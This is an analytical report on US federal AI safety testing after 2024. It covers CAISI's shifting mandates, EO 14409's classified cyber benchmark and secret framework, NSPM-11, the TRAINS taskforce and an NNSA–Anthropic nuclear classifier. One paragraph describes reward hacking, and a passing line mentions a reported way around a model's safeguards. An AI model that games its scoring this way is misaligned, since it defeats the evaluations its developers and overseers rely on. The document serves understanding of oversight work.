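The recommendation on protecting AI companies lists the Pentagon, Homeland Security, the center and "other appropriate members" of the intelligence community, as if the center were an intelligence agency. This is probably loose drafting, but a standards office with foreign customers among its partners would not choose to be described that way.

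Recruitment has gone worst, at least recently. In December 2025, NIST invited engineers, biologists and security experts to register interest in joining the center. By September 30, 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* described six teams, including one for cyber and one for chemistry and biology, and stated under each that it was not hiring. The center may have filled its posts or run out of money for them. The AI Action Plan said to "prioritize" recruitment but set no hiring target against which to judge the results.

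Nearly two fifths of the AI Action Plan's recommendations involve the Commerce Department, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, which warns of "immense institutional challenges" in carrying them out. A year after the plan's release, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found progress on a majority of the 103 recommendations. It counted administrative activity as progress, so the finding doesn't show how many of the seventeen involving CAISI were complete.

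### The two mandates compared

The next table compares section 3.3 of NSM-25 with Lutnick's statement and the plan taken together. "Dropped" means only that the 2025 documents do not repeat an item, since neither could cancel it.

| Matter | October 2024 | June and July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with AI companies | Primary contact for testing | Primary contact for testing and joint research | Kept |
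| Unclassified testing | Lead it before a model's release | Lead it, at no particular stage | Kept and widened |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Assess | Assess | Kept |
| Interpretability research | One topic that Commerce and other agencies may pursue | Help DARPA with a program | Kept |
| Nuclear and radiological risks | Energy leads | The center leads on national-security risks in general, with expert agencies | Unclear |
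| Models acting on their own | Assess | No mention among risks to test | Dropped |
| Privacy, discrimination and free expression | Address "as appropriate" | No equivalent tests | Dropped |
| Harassment and impersonation | Write guidance for developers | No task for the center | Dropped |
| Other agencies' test results | Agencies must share them within 30 days | General collaboration | Dropped |
| Findings that a model is dangerous | The institute tells the developer | No procedure | Dropped |
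| Report to the President | Every year | No report | Dropped |
| Foreign AI systems | No specific task | Test them and track their use | Added |
| Data center security, incident response and threat sharing | No specific task | Shared tasks | Added |
| Foreign regulation of American AI | No task in section 3.3 | Oppose it where "burdensome" | Added |

The clearest loss in the 2025 redesign was attention to civil rights, which the White House replaced with a concern about political bias. The center would examine Chinese models for censorship, while federal purchasing rules would keep "top-down ideological bias" out of American ones. The plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that use AI. CSET pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

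The plan still gave impersonation some attention. The White House asked NIST to consider turning an existing program on detecting deepfakes into a guideline for forensic evidence. Such a guideline would help courts recognize a fake after someone has made it, whereas Biden wanted developers to prevent the misuse of their models.

Nuclear risk, which Biden had left to the Energy Department, is harder to classify. The AI Action Plan lists nuclear weapons among the dangers from frontier models and makes the center the lead for evaluating those dangers. The center was probably meant only to coordinate, since the plan calls for collaboration with agencies that have the expertise, but the wording does not keep the earlier exception for nuclear risk.

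The list of risks no longer includes autonomy, but the center still does some work on it. Its Agent Security team studies risks such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Safety researchers have long studied this behavior as a sign that a model may pursue goals its developer did not intend. By calling it a security problem, the center could continue some of the work that "system autonomy" had covered.

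### Weaker, or narrower?

Early commentators disagreed about what the redesign meant. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) expected more attention to commercial AI's potential, alongside continued work on safety and vulnerabilities. In July, Carvao (2025) called the renaming a pivot away from long-term risk and public accountability, toward speed and global competition. In a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

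The institute lost some authority under the 2025 documents. They require neither the shared test results, which had given a small office a claim on its larger partners, nor the yearly report, which had given the White House a reason to read its findings. Lutnick told the center to "coordinate" with the Pentagon and the intelligence community, but he has no authority over either, and the plan only recommends that they cooperate.

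On paper, the redesign left the center with less authority over its partners but a more secure place in the government. It remained the companies' main contact and the lead for unclassified tests, the two roles that matter most for getting access to models. It also gained the endorsement of a new president, whose administration could have closed it. For an office that had depended on Biden's support, that endorsement may have mattered more than a reporting duty that no one enforced.

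Lutnick narrowed the range of harms the center covers. Discrimination and harassment are gone, and the remaining examples all concern weapons or hacking. But the center's work as a whole grew to include foreign models, data centers, incident response and international standards.

Most of the center's new tasks tie it more closely to national security. The evaluations of Chinese models support competition with China, and several of the plan's recommendations pair the center with intelligence agencies. But some of its work has little to do with security in the ordinary sense. In December 2025, NIST also listed experiments on how much AI raises workers' productivity and comparisons of which systems users prefer. Carvao's reading fits this work better, because it serves American companies more than it protects the public.

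### Two mandates at once

NSM-25 remained in force throughout. Trump had assigned the review under Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025) to three of his advisers and had told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind agency actions that obstructed his policy. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) expected the review to include NSM-25, but only Trump could rescind it, because it was a presidential memorandum. *The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025) observed that he could have done so on his first day.

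Trump may have waited because parts of the memorandum suited him. WilmerHale noted that Biden had used it to speed up government purchases of AI, which Trump's Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, also wanted. Cancelling it early would have removed its instructions on buying AI before the administration had written its own.

The testing tasks therefore remained in force after the redesign. Biden had assigned them to Commerce "acting through" the institute, so renaming the office did not release the department from them. Lutnick could not waive another agency's duty to share its results, and the plan's recommendations did not cancel instructions in a presidential memorandum.

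Officials could mostly follow both the Biden-era and the 2025 documents. Biden had asked for civil rights tests only "as appropriate", so the center could decide that none were appropriate. It could lead the overall work on nuclear risk and still leave the testing to the Energy Department. Autonomy was the hardest case, because Biden had required a lasting ability to test for it and Lutnick had left it out of his list of risks. But Lutnick introduced that list with "such as", so the center could still test for risks he had not named.

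In public, NIST treated the 2025 documents as the ones that mattered. Its *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 5, 2026) cited Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan as the basis for NIST's revised agreements with companies. It did not mention NSM-25, which would remain in effect for another month. The omission doesn't prove that the center ignored its older tasks, but a small staff would naturally put the current president's priorities first. The tasks that appeared only in NSM-25, such as the yearly report and the roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests, would have been the easiest to neglect.

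The overlap ended on June 5, 2026, when Trump rescinded Biden's NSM-25 and "associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), without specifying which guidance. The phrase probably refers to the rules on agencies' own use of AI that accompanied NSM-25, but it could also cover the institute's unfinished guidance for developers.

That left the center with Lutnick's directives and the plan. In late July, Whitford and Dress (2026) reported in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's approach to security vulnerabilities had "veered" from the plan. NIST nevertheless wrote in its September 2026 update that the seventeen taskings "remain relevant".

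## The June 2026 orders and the shift of the lead to the NSA and Treasury

On June 2, 2026, in EO 14409, Trump told the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to set up a voluntary arrangement for seeing the strongest models early. Commerce, the center's parent department, got only a consulting role. The order moved part of the work covered by NSM-25 to other agencies, and Trump rescinded NSM-25 on June 5.

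### How the orders came about

The administration was reacting mainly to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. It could find complicated flaws in software and work out how to exploit them, so a hacker would need much less time to prepare an attack. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Defenders could use the same skill to repair their systems if they got such a model before attackers did.

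The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings about Mythos and similar models with companies and trade groups around the end of April. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. A day after that report, Commerce extended its civilian center's reach by announcing new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach.

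Trump was due to sign a broader version of the order on May 21 but postponed the signing, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of the text. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, relays reports that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, and other technology leaders. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14. Trump settled on 30 days, which the law firm A&O Shearman considers the most significant change in the final text.

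BGR also found that the signed order added the Commerce Secretary to the officials who must be consulted. In May, the White House had apparently been ready to set up a new system of model testing without formally consulting the Commerce Department, which already ran one.

### Who decides under EO 14409

In section 3 of the order, as published by the White House, Trump assigned the work to the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the CISA director. They had 60 days, until August 1, 2026. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, and the Commerce Secretary acting through the NIST director. The text does not name the center. NIST could still ask the center's staff for advice, but the three lead agencies were free to ignore it.

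The agencies' first task was to develop a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and other Pentagon officials. Commerce is not among those consulted, so NIST may comment on the design of the process but has no formal say in the outcome. Trump's wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models cross it. The director probably does both, since someone has to apply the threshold to each model.

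The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not define a trusted partner. In the same order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models, so organizations like these may be among the intended partners.

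Some press accounts, including Mitchell's, describe the 30 days as a review before public release. Under the order, the period ends when the developer releases the model to its partners, who might then have it for weeks before the public does. The government could therefore see a model much more than 30 days before ordinary customers do.

Treasury's place at the head of the list is surprising, and the order gives no reason for it. Trump also put Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, perhaps because banks are obvious targets. Treasury's contribution to testing models is less clear. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA, CISA, the Pentagon, the National Cyber Director and the science adviser in connection with the benchmark and the framework, but not Treasury, so its lead in testing may be largely formal.

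The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall below the threshold. Biden had asked the institute to assess biological and chemical risks as well as cyber ones, and the center is still responsible for those tests under its 2025 mandate.

In section 3(c), Trump ruled out using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials cannot treat the framework as a license. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

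The center lost less in EO 14409 than it might seem. Biden had already given classified cyber testing to the NSA, and the new order doesn't stop the center from running its own unclassified tests. But under Biden, the NSA's classified work was meant to complement a program that the institute led. The classified result now determines which models the government treats as special, and that status leads to the offers of early access and help in choosing partners. A company with a powerful hacking model therefore has good reason to care more about the NSA's opinion than the center's.

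### What NSPM-11 put in place of NSM-25

Trump addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen officials, and the Commerce Secretary was not one of them. The text on the White House site does not mention Commerce, NIST or the center. This may be because NSPM-11 is mostly about how military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI, in which Commerce has a minor role. But NSM-25 had also dealt with safety testing, and Trump rescinded all of it.

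The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called Biden's memorandum outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". This criticism fits Biden's rules on agencies' own use of AI better than the testing of models for hacking or weapons risks. The privacy group EPIC objected that Trump's replacement gives agencies little guidance on how to protect constitutional rights. Klare was more positive in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, and saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" toward AI in the two June documents. That description fits EO 14409 better than NSPM-11, in which Trump told agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay".

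Several of the new tasks are close to the center's work:

- The NSA director, acting for the Pentagon, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI within 120 days, by October 3, 2026.
- The NSA's AI Security Center, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence director had the same deadline for forming partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology. These may include joint exercises in which staff attack a model to find its weaknesses.
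- White House officials had 90 days to write a plan for computing resources, which should include a test range for national-security uses of AI.
- The intelligence director must give priority to collecting and analysing foreign AI technology, while the State Department works out how to share the findings with allies.

The testing methods due in October are only a partial substitute for the institute's old program. They cover systems that national-security agencies use, and include ways to keep high-security systems working. An agency might use them to check that a model summarizes intelligence reliably, but that would reveal little about whether the same model could help someone attack a power grid. The two agencies had to send the methods to the science adviser and the National Cyber Director for review before publication "where appropriate". The agencies could therefore have met or missed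 the deadline without anyone outside the government finding out.

NSPM-11 also has no equivalent of Biden's single point of contact for companies. Trump told agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable", which allows several offices to approach the same developer.

### The dispute with Anthropic

One part of NSPM-11 probably resulted from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The company had objected to the possible use of its Claude models for mass surveillance inside the United States and for autonomous weapons, according to Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks*. In February 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred it from selling to the government. Anthropic challenged this in court.

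In NSPM-11, Trump told national-security agencies to ensure that no company could disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government knew and approved. As far as the law permits, agency heads must order the end of contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. He did not name Anthropic, but these passages bring it to mind.

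The rule on contracts could have interfered with testing, because the NSA may struggle to examine a company's models if the Pentagon refuses to do business with that company. Those models could be the ones the NSA most needs to see. Trump therefore let agencies make exceptions for "test and evaluation arrangements", among other purposes. Each exception can last up to a year, and the head of the agency must report it in writing to the science adviser and the national security adviser within 30 days. The center probably does not need an exception, since its agreements with developers are voluntary research arrangements, not purchases for national-security systems.

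### Which of the center's tasks survived

The next table lists the main testing tasks in NSM-25 and what still supported each one after June 5, 2026. "Lost" means no other published document requires the work, though an agency may still choose to do it.

| Task under NSM-25 | Remaining support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Act as the main contact for AI developers | Lutnick's 2025 statement | Survived |
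| Lead unclassified cyber, biological and chemical tests | Lutnick's statement and the Action Plan | Survived |
| Develop or recommend benchmarks and other methods | Lutnick's statement and the Action Plan | Survived |
| Write guidance for developers on misuse | Lutnick's general instruction to write guidelines | Optional in this form |
| Test how far models can act on their own | Lutnick's open-ended list of risks | Optional |
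| Receive other agencies' test results within 30 days | None | Lost |
| Tell developers when an agency finds a model dangerous | None | Lost |
| Report to the President every year | None | Lost |
| Help plan classified chemical and biological tests | A general recommendation in the Action Plan | Specific tasks lost |
| Help the NSA develop classified cyber tests | EO 14409, with NIST consulted | Replaced |
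| Support Energy's nuclear and radiological tests | A general recommendation in the Action Plan | Specific tasks lost |

The center kept the tasks that the Commerce Secretary can assign alone but lost most of those that depended on the President's authority over other departments.

The center's remaining tasks are less secure than before, because a new Commerce Secretary could quickly withdraw Lutnick's instructions. Gizmodo reported that the White House also limited the center's public reports in the same month.

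The timing hurt biological and chemical testing most. Trump limited the new benchmark to cyber capability on June 2, and Biden's plan for classified tests ended on June 5. Neither June document, as published, assigns anyone to test models for help with biological or chemical weapons. The center can still run such tests, but it may not see the intelligence that would make them realistic. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex by September 3, 2026, which could contain further testing tasks, so the gap may be smaller than it appears from the published text.

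### The August framework

An official told reporters on August 3, 2026 that the White House had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the official would not describe the framework's contents or say when companies would start using it. An official also confirmed to CBS News that the text was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

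White House staff met companies the next day to go through it. They included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Forlini described the document as a current draft and was unsure whether it was finished, so the companies may still have had some influence over it.

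Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Only participating companies would get the details. EO 14409 classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. A White House official responded that the government will not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

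Coleman (2026) wrote in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that the framework leaves out open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and encourages companies to share covered models as close to public release as possible. This is a newsletter's summary, and Axios reported only that the participants discussed open-source models. If Coleman is right, the framework does not provide the "equal playing field" for highly capable open-source and closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic had requested, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

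One argument for leaving out open models is that the government can test them after release without anyone's permission, and a private review makes less sense when the developer will soon release the model to everyone. But early warning could be especially valuable for open models, because their developers cannot recall downloaded copies.

It is also unclear who may become a trusted partner and whether foreign governments qualify. Britain has an interest because its institute tested OpenAI's o1 alongside the American one before the model's release. British officials did not respond to Axios's questions, and the European Union declined to comment.

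The White House has not explained the secrecy. Publishing the benchmark might help an attacker, or let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. Neither concern applies to most of what the framework should contain, such as the rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and access by government staff. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

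Small developers complain that they cannot prepare for rules they have not seen. By September a coalition from the left and right was calling for the rules to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed independent assessments of models and public criteria for choosing trusted partners in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

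CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. It was also unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still did not know. The White House does not appear to have released it since. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, refers to details leaked to the press, but no full copy seems to have surfaced.

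### One model's route through the process

Suppose an American company is finishing a closed model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company plans to release it to a group of banks and power companies on March 31 and to the public on May 1.

The company decides whether to approach the government, and EO 14409 does not specify which office it should call. The company might start with the center, which on paper is still the main contact for testing, or with the National Cyber Director's office, which Coleman names as the host of the August meeting.

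Government testers then run the model through the classified benchmark. Treasury, the NSA and CISA are jointly responsible for the process, though the NSA probably does much of the technical work. The NSA director decides whether the model is covered, and the order provides no appeal. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", so the company may learn the result but not exactly where the threshold lies.

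If the model is not covered, the company can carry on with its plans. The center might still test it for biological and chemical risks under a separate agreement, but even an alarming result in those tests would not make the model covered.

If the director finds that the model is covered, the company can still refuse the government access. If it agrees, it can grant access from March 1 at the earliest, 30 days before the banks and power companies receive the model. The order sets no minimum, so two days of access would also count. The company and the government choose the trusted partners together, but the order does not name the official who represents the government or explain what happens if the two sides disagree.

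On May 1, two months after the government first saw the model, the company decides whether to release it to the public. EO 14409 gives nobody a veto, even if the NSA director thinks the model is far too dangerous to release. Commerce might be able to stop the release through export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners.

### Licensing or voluntary cooperation

Commerce used export controls in this way on June 12, 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and concludes that a company now needs the government's permission to launch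 a frontier model. Coleman adds that Amazon had reportedly told officials how a user could get around the safeguards.

Anthropic agreed to strengthen Fable 5's filters and work with officials on security, and the model returned on July 1. Mythos 5 returned only for some American organizations. OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, after the administration reportedly approved the release.

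*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these events together amount to licensing. In its view, the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, all without a law from Congress. It also warns of favoritism, because officials could secretly hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. The Center is a progressive think tank hostile to Trump. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October list of open questions, so the two pieces are not independent support for the argument.

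Critics on the other side of politics have reached a similar conclusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, told Fortune (2026) that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the June 12 directive "standardless". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that same month that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, but only with outside assessments and protection against political favoritism.

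However, EO 14409 does not create a licensing requirement. Companies can stay out of the framework without penalty under the order, and section 3(c) forbids officials to read the section as permission to create such a requirement. Commerce acted against Anthropic under export powers that it would have had without the order. The events of June and early July are also poor evidence of how the framework works, because the agencies had not yet finished it. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

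The reply is legally correct but much less convincing as a description of a company's choices. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, describes the order as voluntary in form but notes the lasting arrangements it creates, including the NSA's benchmark and the review period. A developer deciding whether to cooperate also knows that officials asked Anthropic to wait, that Anthropic did not, and that Commerce then forced its models off the market, so few companies would ignore the next request. The reply would be more convincing if a developer had declined to join the framework, released a model with strong hacking abilities anyway and faced no retaliation, but there is no public example of this so far.

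The dispute may also weaken companies' trust in the center. They had reason to trust it partly because it could not punish them, but the export controls came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in the same department. A developer that shares an unreleased model with the center may now wonder whether the findings will reach the officials who can block the model.

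## How the TRAINS taskforce brings agencies together

On November 20, 2024, four weeks after Biden signed NSM-25, the institute announced that it would chair a new group of agencies, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST assigned the group to identify, measure and manage AI's effects on national security and public safety. The announcement came just before the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, in San Francisco.

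The taskforce was to cover nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities, "and more". This range was wider than the institute's own, because Biden had left testing AI models for nuclear risks to the Energy Department and had not included conventional weapons among the risks he told the institute to assess. The list does not name "system autonomy", which he did tell the institute to assess, though "and more" may have been meant to include it.

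Trump had won the election two weeks earlier and planned to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported doubts about the institute's future, so the taskforce the agencies were joining might soon lose the institute as its chair.

### The members and what they can add

NIST wrote that each member would lend its expertise, technical infrastructure and resources, but gave no details. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from each office's ordinary work. The names of the laboratories come from the version of NIST's announcement on the Energy Department's website.

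| Department | Office | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | The institute, as chair | Agreements with developers, and through them access to unreleased models |
| Pentagon | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | Knowledge of how armed forces use AI, which the institute would need to judge conventional military risks |
| Pentagon | National Security Agency | Intelligence on foreign hackers' methods and targets; staff and computers cleared for secret work |
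| Energy | The department itself | Control of restricted nuclear information, including decisions about who may see it |
| Energy | Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories | Scientists and engineers who design and maintain nuclear weapons |
| Energy | Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River national laboratories | Research on reactors, nuclear materials, chemistry and biology; some of the world's largest computers |
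| Homeland Security | The department itself | Assessments of chemical and biological threats |
| Homeland Security | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Knowledge of which attacks would do most damage to power grids, hospitals and other essential services |
| Health and Human Services | National Institutes of Health | Biologists who can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work |

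NIST did not list the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) by name, although NNSA had the main role in testing AI models for nuclear risks under NSM-25. NIST may have counted it as part of the Energy Department. NNSA oversees the three weapons laboratories in the table.

Five weeks after the taskforce was founded, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State published its own account of it. The laboratory's two representatives were Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist who runs its subcommittee on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who leads its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Baweja expected the taskforce to let experts evaluate models before release and determine whether people could use them for harm. Hodas hoped to learn which safeguards a new model might need, and said that organizations often adopt AI before anyone understands its limits.

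Neither is a weapons specialist by job title. A psychologist is still useful, because a model's danger depends partly on whether an ordinary person can follow its advice. The two could also find a chemist or a nuclear engineer among their colleagues when a test required one. But both were describing work they expected to do, and PNNL's article does not mention any test that the laboratory had already joined.

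### How a joint test works

The members agreed to do two kinds of work together. The first was to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks. If the NSA and the institute test the same model with different questions and scoring rules, nobody can tell whether a difference in their results comes from the model or the tests. A shared method removes that problem even when the questions have to stay secret. For instance, the institute could publish a way of scoring hacking tasks, and the NSA could apply it to secret tasks on its own computers.

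The second was to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. A risk assessment covers more than the model. For example, a red team might find that a model can explain how to disrupt a water plant's controls, but someone who knows the industry has to say whether real plants use those controls and whether an operator would notice in time.

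Suppose the center receives an unreleased model and wants to know how much it would help someone make a chemical weapon. Homeland Security's specialists could identify the steps where would-be attackers usually fail. A chemist at a national laboratory could then write questions and a marking scheme for similar but harmless procedures. The center's staff would put the questions to the model, and the chemist would check the answers for errors an automated scorer might miss. If the results were worrying, a cleared team could repeat the exercise with real chemical agents in a secure facility.

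No public account describes a taskforce exercise in this much detail. The nearest known case is the test of OpenAI's o1 around the time the taskforce was founded, when experts from the NSA and CISA reviewed the model's attempts at hacking tasks. The taskforce may have arranged that review, or the institute may have asked two agencies it already knew.

By May 2026 the arrangement had become more regular, according to the center. When it announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST wrote that evaluators from across government "may participate in evaluations and regularly provide feedback" through the taskforce. The word "regularly" is the best evidence that members did real work, since "may" means only that outsiders could be present. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but NIST did not report how many involved another agency. Developers often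 supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, which matters because weapons experts learn little from a model that refuses to answer.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. So an agency that has secret threat information but no agreement of its own with a developer might get to examine an unreleased model by joining the center's test.

### What the chair cannot order

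As chair, the center can call a meeting and propose a test, but it is a Commerce office and cannot order the Pentagon or the Energy Department to take part, or the NSA to lend its hacking specialists. NIST did not mention a budget, deadlines or a way to settle disagreements in the founding announcement.

Funding may be a more ordinary obstacle. Contractors run nearly all of the national laboratories (Battelle manages Pacific Northwest, for example), and their researchers generally charge their time to funded projects. A laboratory can easily send someone to a meeting, but lending a team of chemists for several weeks is harder unless someone pays for their time.

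Secrecy also limits the chair, because an agency can attend every meeting and still withhold what it knows about a particular pathogen or software flaw. The 30-day rule on sharing test results ended with NSM-25 in June 2026, so members now share their results only if they choose to.

Agencies have reasons to contribute to the taskforce. The center has the relationships with developers, and an agency that contributes nothing may not hear about the next model. Voluntary groups can work well this way as long as the chair controls something the other members want. The NSA and the Energy Department can increasingly get the same models directly, and the taskforce would lose much of its appeal if they no longer needed the center for access.

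### Growth without names

In a note added to the founding announcement on May 4, 2026, NIST said the taskforce had "continued to expand" under the center and now included participants from more than ten agencies. NIST did not name the new agencies.

Five weeks earlier, on March 27, NIST (2026) had shown its advisory committee a slide listing the taskforce's "current members": the center, Homeland Security (including CISA), the Energy Department, the Pentagon, the NSA and NIH. These were the same agencies as at the founding. The original list exceeds ten only if each national laboratory counts as an agency.

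Several agencies could have joined in those five weeks, but "continued to expand" suggests slower growth. More likely, the slide was out of date, or the May figure includes people who attend even though their agencies are not formal members (NIST wrote "participants", not "members"). The taskforce probably did grow, but outsiders cannot check this or tell what expertise the growth brought. The intelligence agencies could plausibly have joined, because Lutnick had told the center to work with them. Neither they nor the State Department was among the announced members.

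Another possible member of the taskforce is the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. But GSA has its own memorandum of understanding with the center for evaluating AI that agencies might buy through a shared platform called USAi. The center evidently works with some agencies individually, so an agency's cooperation with the center is poor evidence that the agency belongs to the taskforce.

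### What the taskforce has produced

No published benchmark, risk assessment or test report is known to be the taskforce's own work. In the March slides, NIST credited the center with two reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, research on hijacking AI agents and several guidelines. The slide on the taskforce lists its goals and members but no results.

The taskforce's goals partly explain its lack of public products. One is to distribute findings to "key partners" in the government's national security community for use in their own missions. A report for the NSA on a model's hacking skills would meet that goal without anyone else seeing it. The members may therefore have been active, but without public products, NIST's description of their work has no outside support.

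The taskforce was meant to help with work like the center's draft on evaluating "uplift", the extra help a person gets from a model compared with other tools. The center requested comments on the draft in late 2026. Measuring uplift in weapons work would need biologists, chemists and security experts, most of whom work for the taskforce's other member agencies. NIST's listing attributes the draft to the center and doesn't show whether those agencies contributed.

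In the slides, NIST also linked the taskforce to the Action Plan's recommendation to build and maintain national-security evaluations. The taskforce began as a way to carry out Biden's memorandum, but by March 2026 it had become part of the center's response to Trump's plan. NIST called the center a "central hub" for testing among the agencies in the same slides.

### NNSA's direct work with Anthropic

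Some of the government's most sensitive AI testing began before the taskforce was formed in November 2024. NNSA started testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that April, four months before the institute signed its own agreement with the company. Staff tested whether people could misuse the model for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. NNSA then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot program due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not publish the findings.

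Companies have good reasons to go straight to NNSA. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports that experts at workshops held in 2025 by an industry body and a Vienna research center warned that the nuclear risks of AI are difficult to assess without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information, which developers usually lack.

After about a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations, to separate worrying questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into the classifier and wrote hundreds of artificial test prompts based on examples from NNSA. NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labeled the prompts correctly.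 This arrangement protected both NNSA's secrets and the privacy of users' conversations.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas Anthropic describes nuclear conversations of any kind as rare among real users. The false-alarm result therefore rests on the harmless prompts, perhaps 80 if there were 300 in all. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of events in the Middle East as misuse. Anthropic found that a second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from company staff who did not know it was running.

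Anthropic's partnership with NNSA is far better documented than anything from the taskforce, with a start date, named models, a division of labor and a product in use. However, most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting the partnership as a success. The public record is less clear about whether NNSA has done similar work with other developers.

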